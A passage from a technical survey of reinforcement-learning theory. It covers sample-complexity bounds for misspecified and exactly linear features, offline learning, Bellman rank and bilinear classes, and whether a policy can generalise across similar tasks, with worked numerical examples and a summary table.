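Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, asked instead how much loss the agent has to accept. Their method uses optimal experimental design, a classical way of choosing which measurements to take. The agent picks a small core set of actions whose feature vectors span the others well, tries each of them once and fits the weights by least squares. The prediction for any action is then a weighted sum of the measured rewards, and the sizes of those weights add up to at most √(2*d*). If each measured reward is off the linear model by at most ε, the prediction is off by at most ε√(2*d*), plus another ε for the action's own deviation. An agent that takes the action with the highest prediction therefore loses at most

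$$2\varepsilon\left(1+\sqrt{2d}\right),$$

and the core set has at most 4*d* log log *d* + 16 actions, however many actions there are in total.

For the 33,272 features of the tree, the loss is at most about 518ε. When the error ε is 0.1, this bound guarantees nothing, because no reward exceeds 1. Guaranteeing a loss below ½ requires an error under about 0.001, a hundredth of the error in the hard example. The agent then needs about 312,000 queries instead of hundreds of millions. This saves only samples, because finding the core set takes on the order of *kd*² steps of computation, about 6 × 10¹⁷ here.

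The matching lower bound rises steeply as the error in the features grows. With the number of features still at 33,272, the permitted loss still at ½, and as many actions as necessary, the formula of Lattimore and colleagues gives a bound of only 388 queries for some sets of features with an error of 0.02. The bound is 1.6 million queries at an error of 0.03 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at 0.05.

Supervised learning has no such threshold. With *n* examples, the average squared error of a linear fit is of order *d*/*n* + ε², with no factor multiplying ε². For the 33,272 features, bringing *d*/*n* down to 0.01 needs a few million examples, ignoring constants. A large error on a rare input adds little to the average, but an agent that picks the action with the highest prediction tends to choose actions whose predictions are too high.

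Lattimore and colleagues extend their method to tasks with many steps, provided the agent has a generative model and the features approximate the values of every policy. The guaranteed loss is of order ε√*d*/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. If the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 30 steps, it multiplies the loss bound by 900. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that this dependence on the horizon cannot be improved.

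Online learners have a similar threshold in at least one setting. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) assumes deterministic transitions and requires only that the features approximate Q★. Whenever the algorithm works out the value of a state-action pair, it stores that value with the pair's features. It predicts the value of a new pair by least squares if the stored pairs are enough for a reliable prediction. Otherwise, it tries the action and works out the value from the states that follow. For linear predictors, it needs to do this only about *d* times, up to logarithmic factors.

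The method finds the optimal policy if the error is below a constant times ρ/√*d*, again up to logarithmic factors, where ρ is the smallest difference in value between a best action and a worse one. Du, Lee and colleagues also adapt the tree argument to show that no algorithm using polynomially many samples can tolerate a much larger error in the worst case. In the tree, ρ is 1, so the threshold is around 0.005, ignoring constants.

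### Do good representations suffice after all?

In the settings above, approximately correct features are enough if their error is small compared with 1/√*d*, but they may not be if the error is a few per cent and there are tens of thousands of features. Adding features does not always help, because the factor √*d* grows with each one and the error may not shrink fast enough to compensate. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, note that a more complex model can perform worse even with infinite data.

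Researchers disagree about how natural the hard example is. Du and colleagues argue that it is not pathological, because almost any random choice of features produces it. Van Roy and Dong's analysis suggests a less alarming reading, that random vectors do little more than label the states, so nobody would expect them to help an agent find a reward. The features of a network trained on the task depend on the task's rewards, and the theorem does not show that such features are typically hard to use. It does show that an error bound and a feature count are not enough for a guarantee at moderate error, so a designer who wants one must also know something else about the features or the weights.

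Lattimore and colleagues were "only modestly optimistic" that sparsity would help, but *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) later proved that it can. If only *s* of the weights are non-zero, on the order of (*d*/ε)^*s* queries are enough to find an action whose loss is proportional to ε, without the factor √*d*. This removes the exponential dependence on *d*, but the number of queries rises quickly with *s*. For 33,272 features and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 330,000 queries for one non-zero weight, ignoring constants, and about 10¹¹ for two, which is far more than trying every leaf of the tree.

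The structure of the features can also reduce the amplification. *Beyond Least Squares*, by Maran and Szepesvári, shows that for least squares the amplification is governed by the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which the fitting procedure can magnify an error at any single point. This constant depends on the features and the distribution of the data. Their 2026 work covers kernels, which are similarity functions that stand in for an infinite list of features. The general bound on the amplification is the square root of an effective dimension, but for some common kernels on a fixed data distribution it grows only logarithmically.

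When the agent chooses its own data, Maran and Szepesvári get a comparable improvement by splitting the action space into regions and fitting a separate predictor in each, so an error in one region cannot distort the predictions in another. This works for kernels that become simpler on smaller regions, including the widely used Matérn family. It does not work for all kernels, and they also construct one for which the amplification on fixed data reaches the full square root.

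## Are exactly correct features enough?

Approximate features can fail in the tree because the reward could be in any position without exceeding their error. Exact features remove this ambiguity. Suppose that Q★ equals a weighted sum of *d* known features for every state and action. Then *d* exact measurements of Q★, at state-action pairs with linearly independent features, would give the agent the weights and therefore the best action in every state. But the agent can measure Q★ directly only at the last step, where it equals the immediate reward. At earlier steps, Q★ also includes the reward from playing optimally afterwards, which the agent does not yet know how to do.

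Exactly correct features are enough in a fully deterministic environment, but even a little randomness can change that. In the deterministic case, Wen and Van Roy's method makes at most *d* mistakes over any number of episodes, because each mistake gives a new equation for the weights.

### One good action among a billion

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that exact features may not help even an agent with a generative model. In their example, every state has the same large set of actions and the same best action. Each action has its own unit vector from a nearly orthogonal set. An action's features consist of one extra number and this vector multiplied by a scale that depends on the state and the action. The weights point along the best action's vector.

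The best action gives an immediate reward, after which the agent can earn nothing more. Any other action gives no reward and leads one level down a tree, where the agent faces the same choice for a smaller reward. Repeating an earlier action ends the game without a reward. Exact linearity requires the reward to shrink at each level. A wrong action's vector is nearly orthogonal to the weights, so its Q★ must be small. Its Q★ also equals the reward for the best action on the next level, so that reward must be small too. If the inner products are at most γ, the scale shrinks by a factor of (1 − γ)/(2γ) per level, which is 4.5 for γ = 0.1.

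With γ = 0.1, vectors of 16,636 dimensions are enough for 2³⁰ actions, as in the tree of the previous section. Let the episode have 14 steps. At the start, the best action is worth about 0.39 and every other action at most 0.09. At the last step, a wrong action pays 1 at most once in about 4.2 billion tries. The agent can therefore find the best action only by guessing it or by collecting billions of samples at the last step. Any method that loses at most 0.07 on every such task needs at least 75 million queries on average on one of them. In general, the bound is

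$$\min\left\{e^{\Omega(d)},\ \Omega(2^H)\right\},$$

where Ω means "at least a constant times".

The number of steps matters as well as the number of actions. In a one-step task with exact features, the number of queries needed is polynomial in *d*, however many actions there are. The natural extension to H steps fits the last step by least squares, uses the fitted values as rewards for the step before, and so on back to the start. Each fit can multiply the error from the following step by about √(2*d*), so the number of queries needed for the method's guarantee grows like (2*d*)^H.

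### Fewer actions

The bound does not depend on having a billion actions, which few real agents have. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) proved that the number of queries needed can be exponential in min{*d*^(1/4), √H} once the number of actions reaches about that quantity.

The hidden object is a string of *p* plus and minus signs. The agent guesses one string after another, and each guess must differ from the last in at least a quarter of its signs. Every wrong guess reduces the reward the agent can still earn. Q★ is a polynomial of degree four in the hidden signs, so about *p*⁴ features make it exactly linear. Ignoring constants, *p* = 100 gives 100 actions, 10,000 steps and 100 million features. The number of actions is realistic, but the bound becomes large only for very long tasks with very many features.

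If transitions are deterministic and the number of actions A is fixed, a polynomial number of queries is enough, even if the rewards are random. The number of queries is bounded by a polynomial in (*d*H/ε)^A, where ε is the permitted loss. For *d* = 100 features, H = 10 steps and ε = 0.1, (*d*H/ε)^A is 10⁸ with two actions and 10⁴⁰ with ten. The method extends TensorPlan, a planner from *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (2021) for tasks in which V★ is linear. Weisz, Szepesvári and György left open whether the method can also work for linear Q★ with random transitions.

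Splitting each choice among a billion actions into 30 binary choices does not avoid the problem in general. The agent then passes through new states in which it has only partly chosen an action, and it needs features for those states too. The lower bound implies that no general method can supply a small set of such features.

### A clear winner in every state

In the example with a billion actions, the best action is only slightly better than the others near the end of the episode. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that a larger difference does not solve the problem for online learners, even though rough estimates would then be enough to identify the best action.

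Their example has one state for each action, plus a terminal state. Taking action *j* leads to state *j* with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise the episode effectively ends. Again one hidden action is best in every state, now by at least 1/24. The agent learns nothing about which action this is unless it plays that action or the episode lasts to the final step. With 5,990 features there can be 2³⁰ actions. Over 30 steps, the chance of lasting to the end is at most 2⁻²⁹, or one in 537 million. An agent that plays a million episodes therefore has less than half a per cent chance of learning anything useful. In general, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best takes a number of episodes exponential in min{*d*, H}.

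The same task is easy for an agent that can return to states it has visited. When a step ends the episode, the agent goes back and tries again. Each step takes at most six tries on average, so the agent reaches the last step after at most 174 queries on average. The rewards there are exact linear functions of the features, so the agent can learn the weights with about 6,000 more queries. That is roughly 6,200 queries in total, whereas an online agent would need hundreds of millions of episodes just to see the last step once. With a generative model, the agent can query the last step directly.

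Repeated access helps in general because it stops errors from accumulating. Suppose the best action is always better than the others by at least Δ. With a generative model, the agent first measures rewards at the last step until all its predictions there are off by less than Δ/2. The action with the highest prediction is then the best one in every state. Next, the agent samples actions one step earlier and plays the best action afterwards. The total reward is an unbiased sample of Q★, so the fitting error from the last step has no effect. The agent continues backwards, and the number of queries is polynomial in *d*, H and 1/Δ. In the earlier example with a billion actions, Δ is so small at the last step that this method would need billions of samples.

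Online learning becomes feasible if the transitions have more structure. Wang, Wang and Kakade give two conditions under which, together with the gap, a polynomial number of episodes is enough, however many actions there are:

- **Low variance.** No policy's losses are concentrated in rarely visited states.
- **Hypercontractive features.** The features that any policy encounters are spread out roughly like a Gaussian distribution, with no direction that is usually near zero and occasionally very large.

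The example violates both conditions because, for some policies, all the value at late steps comes from the rare episodes that are still running. Requiring that every state be easy to reach under some policy would not be enough, because the example can include a hub from which the agent could reach any state, but which it can enter only by taking the hidden best action.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

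An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, cannot choose any actions. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assumed that the features are exact for every policy's value function, not only for Q★, and that the dataset covers all *d* directions of feature space as evenly as possible. In a one-step task, these conditions guarantee accurate predictions from polynomially many samples. Over H steps, however, even estimating the value of one given policy can take on the order of (*d*/2)^H samples.

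One example has 200 features and 10 steps, with 100 ordinary states and one special state at each step. Only the ordinary states appear in the dataset. The special state's feature vector is the sum of 100 of the ordinary feature vectors, divided by 10 to give it length 1. Because values are linear in the features, if those 100 vectors all have the same value *v*, the special state has value 100*v*/10 = 10*v*. One of the two actions leads from every ordinary state to the special state of the next step. An error shared by all the ordinary states therefore grows tenfold in the prediction for the special state, passes to the ordinary states one step earlier, grows tenfold again, and so on.

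Over ten steps, the factor is 10¹⁰. At the last step, ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or 10⁻¹⁰. Every policy starting from the first special state has value 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Distinguishing the two cases using the dataset takes on the order of 10²⁰ samples, although the task has only 1,010 states and two actions. An online agent could distinguish them in one episode.

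The errors grow more slowly if the data resemble what the policy will encounter. The guarantee for least squares contains a product with one factor for each step. Each factor is the largest ratio of a feature direction's prominence in the states and actions the policy reaches next to its prominence in the data. Over 30 steps, the product is about 17 if each factor is 1.1, and about a billion if each is 2.

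Offline learning can also fail because the dataset contains too much. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume a stronger form of coverage called concentrability. In their example, the data gives every state-action pair at least a sixteenth of the probability that any policy gives it at any step. The learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right for every policy. By the log *N* formula, a supervised learner could choose between two candidates with about 220 examples (for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05). But the offline learner needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

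In a three-step version, the agent chooses at the start between a sure reward of 3/8 and a gamble. The gamble leads to a random "planted" state, which gives a reward of 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. There are two possible tasks, one with α = 1/4, where the sure reward is better, and one with α = 1/2, where the gamble is. The dataset mixes the planted states with unplanted ones that no policy can reach, and nothing marks which are which. Unplanted states lead either to the zero-reward outcome or to a third outcome, whose reward never appears in the dataset.

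| | Gamble pays α = 1/4 | Gamble pays α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to the third outcome | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of data showing a reward of 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of data showing a reward of 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of data showing the third outcome | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The overall proportions are the same in each version, so the learner can tell the versions apart only by seeing the same states repeatedly. With 10¹⁸ states and 50,000 samples, the learner will still be wrong with probability at least a quarter in one of the versions. An online agent could take the gamble about a hundred times and average the results.

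Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound for data from real policies, which contain no unreachable states. In their construction, the learner mostly sees states that policies rarely reach. If the transitions are deterministic, concentrability and a correct list of candidates are enough. The example of Wang, Foster and Kakade has deterministic transitions, but it is hard because its dataset leaves out the special states, which violates concentrability.

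### What has to be added

A stronger assumption is that the features are exact for every policy's value function. An agent can then evaluate its current policy from complete episodes, improve it and repeat, without knowing the optimal policy first. A polynomial number of samples is enough, even online. However, the first online method with such a guarantee is computationally intractable, according to Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*. Their method is efficient, but it requires deterministic transitions. Once the agent has enough data on all the actions in a state, it freezes its choice there. From each episode, it records only the reward from the last state where its choice wasn't frozen onwards. All its choices after that state are frozen, so the record stays valid when the policy changes elsewhere.

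The regret over *T* episodes is of order √(*d*²*H*⁶*T*), up to logarithmic factors. With *d* = 10 features and *H* = 10 steps per episode, it takes on the order of 100 million episodes to guarantee an average loss of 1 per episode, out of a possible 10.

A linear MDP satisfies a stronger condition, which concerns the environment itself. Its rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, so that *r*(*s*,*a*) = φ(*s*,*a*)·*w* and *P*(*s′*|*s*,*a*) = φ(*s*,*a*)·μ(*s′*), where φ is the feature vector. For any function *V* of the next state, it follows that

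$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s') = \phi(s,a)\cdot\Big(w+\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,V(s')\Big).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the features even if *V* is wrong, so when the agent works backwards from a poor estimate, the next regression still has an exactly linear target. Linear Bellman completeness requires this linearity only when *V* comes from a linear predictor. Both conditions allow learning from polynomially many samples. But Ke and colleagues point out that adding a feature can break completeness, because the larger class contains new predictors that must also satisfy it. Adding features never breaks the assumption that every policy's value function is linear.

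For tasks of low Bellman rank, the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues tests candidate value functions by their Bellman errors. A candidate's Bellman error is its prediction for a state and action, minus the sum of the reward and its highest prediction for the next state. If these errors average zero at every step when the agent follows the candidate's own policy, the agent earns on average exactly what the candidate predicts. The agent repeatedly follows the policy of the remaining candidate with the highest prediction for the start. Q★ is never ruled out, so this prediction is at least the optimal value. If the agent earns about that much, its policy is near-optimal. Otherwise, it observes a large average Bellman error at some step and discards every candidate with a large average error there.

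The Bellman rank bounds how often this can happen. It is the rank of a table of average errors at one step, with a row for each way of reaching that step and a column for each candidate. If the rank is *d*, every row is a combination of *d* of the rows, so roughly *d* informative failures per step are enough.

*Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) generalises this idea with two requirements. The average Bellman error must be at most the size of an inner product between a vector that depends on the candidate and one that depends on how the agent reached the step. A single dataset must also be enough to estimate this inner product for all candidates, so the learner can reuse data as in supervised learning. The number of episodes needed is then polynomial in the dimension, the horizon and 1/ε, and depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. The framework includes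 low Bellman rank, linear Bellman completeness and several kinds of learned model, but it leaves out at least one tractable case, deterministic environments with a linear Q★.

*Bilinear Classes* also introduced the case in which both Q★ and V★ are linear. V★ is the maximum of Q★ over the actions, and a maximum of linear functions is usually not linear, so this is a real addition. Suppose that a candidate predicts *w*·φ(*s*,*a*) for Q★ and θ·ψ(*s*) for V★, where ψ is a feature vector for states. The true weights have an average Bellman error of zero, and subtracting their error from the candidate's gives

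$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] = (w-w^{\star})\cdot\mathbb{E}[\phi(s,a)]-(\theta-\theta^{\star})\cdot\mathbb{E}[\psi(s')].$$

This has the required form because the differences in weights depend only on the candidate, and the averages depend only on how the agent reached the step. Polynomially many episodes are therefore enough, although the computation may be infeasible.

The guarantee requires linearity in every state, including states the agent can never reach. If linearity holds only in the reachable states, Weisz, Szepesvári and György's exponential bound applies, even with a generative model. When linearity holds everywhere, the learner can discard any weights for which the predicted V★ differs from the highest predicted Q★ in some state. It cannot make this check under the weaker condition unless it knows which states are reachable. Weisz, Szepesvári and György consider the weaker condition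 more realistic in robotics, where the reachable states can form a complicated shape that features are unlikely to capture.

The table lists the results for exact features and the structural conditions. S is the number of states, and "polynomial" means polynomial in the dimension, the horizon and 1/ε, and in 1/Δ where there is a gap.

| Assumption | Access | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Q★ linear, exponentially many actions | Generative model | At least min{e^Ω(*d*), Ω(2^H)} |
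| Q★ linear, at least about min{*d*^(1/4), √H} actions | Generative model | 2^Ω(min{*d*^(1/4), √H}) |
| Q★ linear, A actions, deterministic transitions | Local simulator | Polynomial in (*d*H/ε)^A |
| Q★ linear, deterministic transitions and rewards | Online | Polynomial |
| Q★ linear, constant gap, exponentially many actions | Online | At least 2^Ω(min{*d*, H}) |
| Q★ linear, gap of at least Δ | Local simulator or generative model | Polynomial |
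| Q★ linear, gap, and low variance or hypercontractive features | Online | Polynomial |
| Every policy's value function linear | Online | Polynomial |
| Every policy's value function linear, even feature coverage | Fixed dataset | At least Ω((*d*/2)^H) |
| Two candidate value functions, concentrability of 16 | Fixed dataset | At least Ω(S^(1/3)) |
| Linear MDP or linear Bellman completeness | Online | Polynomial |
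| Low Bellman rank | Online | Polynomial, but grows with the number of actions |
| Bilinear class | Online | Polynomial |
| Q★ and V★ linear in all states | Online, with all features known in advance | Polynomial |
| Q★ and V★ linear in reachable states only, at least about min{*d*^(1/4), √H} actions | Generative model | 2^Ω(min{*d*^(1/4), √H}) |

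## Does similarity between tasks make generalisation tractable?

The lower bounds for features concern a single task. An agent that faces many similar tasks could solve one and reuse the policy in the others. This works when the tasks' rewards and transition probabilities are nearly identical. But Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that when the differences are only somewhat larger, finding a policy that works in all the tasks can take exponentially many queries, even though such a policy exists and each task is easy to solve on its own.

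### When a policy carries over

Suppose two tasks have the same states and actions, and no episode in either pays more than 1 in total. Let ξ_r be the largest difference between their rewards for any state and action. Let ξ_tr be the largest total variation distance between their transition probabilities, which is the most that the probability of any event at the next step can differ. A classical result called the Simulation Lemma bounds how much the value of any policy π can change from one task to the other:

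$$\left|V^{\pi}_{M_1}-V^{\pi}_{M_2}\right| \le H\,\xi_r + H\,\xi_{tr}.$$

We can see why by running the policy in both tasks side by side. We can pair the random draws so that the two runs separate with probability at most ξ_tr at each step, and therefore at most Hξ_tr over the episode. If the runs separate, their total rewards differ by at most 1, because an episode's total reward is at most 1. While they stay together, their rewards differ by at most ξ_r per step.

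If H is 20 and both differences are 0.001, no policy's value changes by more than 0.04 between the two tasks. The best policy for the first task is then within 0.08 of the best in the second, because it may lose 0.04 in the move and the second task's own best policy may gain 0.04. When the differences are far below 1/H, an agent can therefore train on any one of the tasks and ignore the rest. When either difference reaches 1/H, which is 0.05 here, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

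This is only partly because the lemma is loose. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study the version with discounted rewards, where the usual proof repeatedly counts the same lost probability. With a discount factor of 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 steps, and if rewards are at most 1 per step, no policy is worth more than 20. If the two tasks have identical rewards and their transitions differ by 0.05, the original lemma allows the value to change by 19, while the exact worst case is 9.7. This worst case occurs when the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step in the first task, but in the second has a 5% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward. A difference of about 1/H can therefore remove nearly half of a policy's value.

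### Weak and Strong Proximity

Tasks that differ by about 1/H need to have something else in common. Malik and colleagues consider two conditions. Both assume that the tasks share their states and actions and differ by at most ξ_r and ξ_tr, and both add a shared policy:

- **Weak Proximity.** A single policy is within α of optimal in every task when the episode begins at the start state.
- **Strong Proximity.** A single policy is within α of optimal in every task from every state.

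Their example of Weak Proximity is a simulated robot that can complete each task by reaching any of several goals, only one of which is the same in all the tasks. Suppose a robot works in a building with one permanent charging dock, and temporary docks open in new places each morning. Reaching any dock earns a reward of 1. Going to the permanent dock is optimal from the start state every day, so Weak Proximity holds with α = 0. But if the robot has strayed into a distant wing and has too few steps left to reach the permanent dock, its best move is towards the nearest temporary dock. That dock is in a different place each day, so no single policy is best from every state every day.

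Strong Proximity would hold if there were no temporary docks and only the reward for docking varied from day to day. The shortest route to the permanent dock would then be best from every state on every day. The corridor whose dock may be at either end satisfies neither condition for small α, because no policy is good in both versions.

When Weak Proximity holds with α = 0, the shared policy is optimal for each task as well as in expectation over tasks, so the agent only has to find that policy and doesn't have to compromise between tasks.

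### An exponential cost for similar tasks

The main theorem of Malik and colleagues makes the problem easy in almost every other respect:

- All tasks have the same deterministic transitions, and their rewards differ by at most order 1/H.
- One policy is exactly optimal from the start state in every task.
- Each task has an optimal policy that is linear in *d* known features, and a known algorithm finds an optimal linear policy with on the order of A·H^k queries, where *k* can be any number from 3 upwards.
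- The agent has a generative model of every task it samples, and sampling tasks is free.

Even so, there are task distributions for which any algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{A^{H},\,2^{d}\right\}$$

queries, according to the theorem, to find a policy whose average value is within ¼ of the best linear policy's, with probability at least ½.

### How the shared policy is hidden

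The proof again uses a tree, this time with many rewarded leaves. With two actions, 64 steps and *k* = 3, the tree is split halfway down into 2³¹ (about two billion) subtrees. In every task, each subtree contains one path that earns the full reward of 1. In one secretly chosen subtree, this path leads to the same leaf in every task, like the permanent dock. In all the other subtrees, it leads to the leaf at a given position, such as fifth from the left, which is the same across these subtrees but changes from task to task. There are about two billion positions, with one task for each.

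A single task is easy because rewards mark the lower part of the path to the leaf. They begin 19 levels below the top of each subtree, where there are 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) states, and every step along the path from there gives a reward of 1/13. The agent picks any subtree, tries both actions in each of these states until one gives a reward, and follows the rewards down to the leaf. This takes about a million queries at most.

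The path the agent finds in one task is almost certainly useless in the next. Averaged over all tasks, any path that misses the shared leaf earns at most 2/H, or about 0.03, while the path to the shared leaf earns 1. Solving more tasks in the same way only reveals more positions that won't recur. To do better, the agent has to look inside the one special subtree, but nothing it observes elsewhere shows which subtree that is. The features don't show it either, because they are nearly orthogonal vectors that don't depend on the rewards. The Simulation Lemma doesn't help, because it only bounds the difference in value by 64/13, or about 4.9, and no episode's total reward can exceed 1.

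The construction supports a smaller exponent than the theorem states. Once the agent has solved a task in one ordinary subtree, it knows which leaf position holds the reward in all the other ordinary ones. It can then test a subtree with a single query, by checking whether the leaf in that position gives the reward. With two billion subtrees, the agent needs about a billion queries for an even chance of finding the special one, which is on the order of 2^(H/2) rather than 2^H. With A actions, it needs on the order of A^(H/2) queries. This is still exponential, but for four actions and 20 steps it means about a million queries instead of 10¹². Splitting the tree further down should bring the exponent closer to H, though with larger reward differences.

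### Adaptation, dynamics and representations

An agent that may practise on the new task has an easier problem, because it can always solve that task from scratch with on the order of A·H^k queries. Earlier training is worthwhile only if it reduces this number. Malik and colleagues prove that a substantial reduction can require exponentially many queries during training. In the tree, an agent that knows the shared leaf needs no queries in a new task. An agent that does not know the shared leaf is as uncertain about the position of the other rewarded leaves as if it had never trained, because it has almost certainly not met this task before.

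The same results hold when the tasks have identical rewards and their transitions differ by order 1/H. In this version, a tree fills the first half of the episode, and each leaf leads into a corridor with a reward at the end. In most corridors, the agent has a 10/H probability of dropping out without a reward at each step, so it gets through all H/2 steps less than 1% of the time. The corridors below the favoured leaves are safe, and again only one favoured leaf is the same in every task.

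The construction must also make each task easy on its own, so in the lower half of the tree, each correct action towards a favoured leaf has a small chance, 1/H^(*k*−1), of taking the agent straight to the reward. An agent that tries both actions often enough at each state can use these jumps to find its way down the tree. The split now comes a quarter of the way through the episode, so by the same count as before, the construction supports a lower bound on the order of A^(H/4).

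These bounds also apply to representation learning. Designers often train a network to map similar states from different tasks to the same feature vector, so that the agent can treat them alike. If the agent could learn such a map with few queries, and then use it to generalise with few more, the whole procedure would contradict the lower bound. Learning a map that makes generalisation this easy must therefore take exponentially many queries in the worst case, even when all the tasks already have the same states. The argument does not apply if the designer already has the map. Malik and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets differently designed traffic signs in different countries, where a known map might extract each sign's meaning.

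### An algorithm for Strong Proximity

If Strong Proximity holds and all tasks have the same deterministic transitions, an agent can generalise with polynomially many queries. The algorithm of Malik and colleagues needs a value oracle, which is a procedure that estimates the most an agent could earn from a given state in a given task, to within an error β. It builds the policy one action at a time, from the first step to the last:

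1. Sample *n* tasks.
2. In each task, replay the actions chosen so far, which lead to the same state everywhere, and then try each available action in a separate episode.
3. Add the reward to the oracle's estimate for the next state.
4. Average these totals over the tasks and keep the action with the highest average.

The number of tasks for each step is

$$n=\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2HA}{\delta}.$$

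With A = 4, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, this is 40,000 × ln 3,200, or about 323,000 tasks per step. Over four actions and 20 steps, the total is about 26 million episodes, each with one call to the oracle. If each call takes a thousand queries, that makes about 26 billion queries.

This is far below the theorem's A^H, which is 10¹², but above the about one million queries that the hidden-path construction supports at this size. The advantage becomes clear in longer tasks. At 40 steps, the algorithm needs about 224 million episodes, while A^(H/2) is about 10¹².

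The resulting policy's average value is within ε + 3αH + 3βH of the best possible. If H = 20 steps and α = β = 0.001, the last two terms add 0.12 to the permitted loss. Malik and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the growth with βH, apart from a logarithmic factor, but leave open whether the growth with αH is necessary.

The algorithm depends on Strong Proximity because it averages the oracle's estimates of what an agent could earn if it knew from then on which task it was in. Under Strong Proximity, the shared policy can earn almost as much from any state without knowing the task, so a high average is a reliable guide. In the tree with the hidden path, both actions at the top have an average of 1, since every subtree contains a rewarded path in every task. The averages therefore do not favour the half with the shared leaf. If the algorithm ends up in an ordinary subtree, the averages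 stay at 1 until the tasks' rewarded paths begin to diverge, and by then it cannot go back.

The guarantee doesn't contain ξ_r, so it holds however much the rewards differ. Tasks with very different rewards can be easy to generalise across if the same behaviour is best in all of them. Without a shared best behaviour, generalisation can be hard even when the rewards are nearly equal. Malik and colleagues conclude that the classical measure of similarity, based on differences in rewards and transitions, is the wrong one for this problem.

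### Random and differing transitions

Malik and colleagues describe their positive result as several steps removed from practice, mainly because it requires deterministic transitions. If transitions are random, the same sequence of actions can lead to different states. If the tasks still share their transitions and the designer keeps simulators of the training tasks, the agent could repeat the averaging in each state it reaches. In the 20-step example, this would require about 1.3 million oracle calls before every action.

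Results on single tasks suggest that assuming deterministic transitions matters for agents that learn online. *Computationally Efficient PAC RL in POMDPs with Latent Determinism and Conditional Embeddings* (2022) gives an algorithm that learns partially observable tasks efficiently when Q★ is linear, the best action is clearly better than the others and the underlying transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, the exponential bound of Wang, Wang and Kakade applies. Ke and colleagues, whose own method needs deterministic transitions, explain one obstacle in random tasks. The next episode may lead somewhere the agent has barely explored, whereas in a deterministic task one episode shows everything that follows from an action under a fixed policy.

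When the number of states S is small, an agent needs neither determinism nor a shared optimal policy to generalise. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that samples a set of training tasks and keeps an optimistic estimate of every policy's value in each of them. It repeatedly picks the policy with the highest average estimate, runs it in every task and updates the estimates. The policy it returns is near-optimal in expectation, and the number of training tasks grows only with the logarithm of the effective size of the policy class, as in supervised learning. But the bound on the number of episodes in each task is of order H²S²A log(SAH)/ε². With 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 14 billion episodes, ignoring constant factors. In the tree, S is exponential in H, so the bound is too large to be useful.

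Generalisation can be tractable without a small state space if the environments share a causal structure. *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) describes each state by several features and assumes that each feature's next value depends on only a few current ones. It also assumes that a single transition model is within a distance λ of the true transitions in every environment. These transitions may be random and may differ between environments. An agent can learn the shared model from a suitably varied set of training environments, using a number of samples polynomial in the number of features. It can then plan for any reward function in an environment it has never seen.

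However, the guarantee leaves an error that more training data cannot remove. For ten binary features that each depend on two others, and 20 steps with rewards of up to 1 each, the bound on this error is about 5 million times λ. Keeping the bound below 1 requires λ to be less than about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Transitions this similar are well within the range where the Simulation Lemma already shows that a policy transfers. The result therefore adds a way to handle new reward functions and many states, but it does not cover environments whose transitions differ by order 1/H.

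Similar dynamics may not save samples when an agent needs a very good policy for the new task. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) give the agent a dataset from a source task whose transitions differ from the target's by at most some amount. They prove that in the worst case the agent still needs on the order of H³SA/ε² samples from the target, as many as it would need without the dataset. For H = 20 steps and an error of ε = 0.01, the bound applies even when the transitions differ by only 0.0012. By the Simulation Lemma, the agent still has a good first policy, but not one within 0.01 of the best. The source data can help if the agent knows that every change in the transition probabilities is at least a certain size, because it can then tell which parts of the source task are still valid.

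An agent that learns from a fixed dataset also needs to know which data came from which environment. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two methods that generalise to new environments from such data, and proves that the guarantee fails if this information is missing.

### Between the two conditions

Malik and colleagues infer that a condition both necessary and sufficient for efficient generalisation must lie between Weak and Strong Proximity, unless the individual tasks are even easier than their theorem assumes. None of the later results above identifies this condition, but the way Malik and colleagues' algorithm works suggests one intermediate condition for tasks with shared deterministic transitions.

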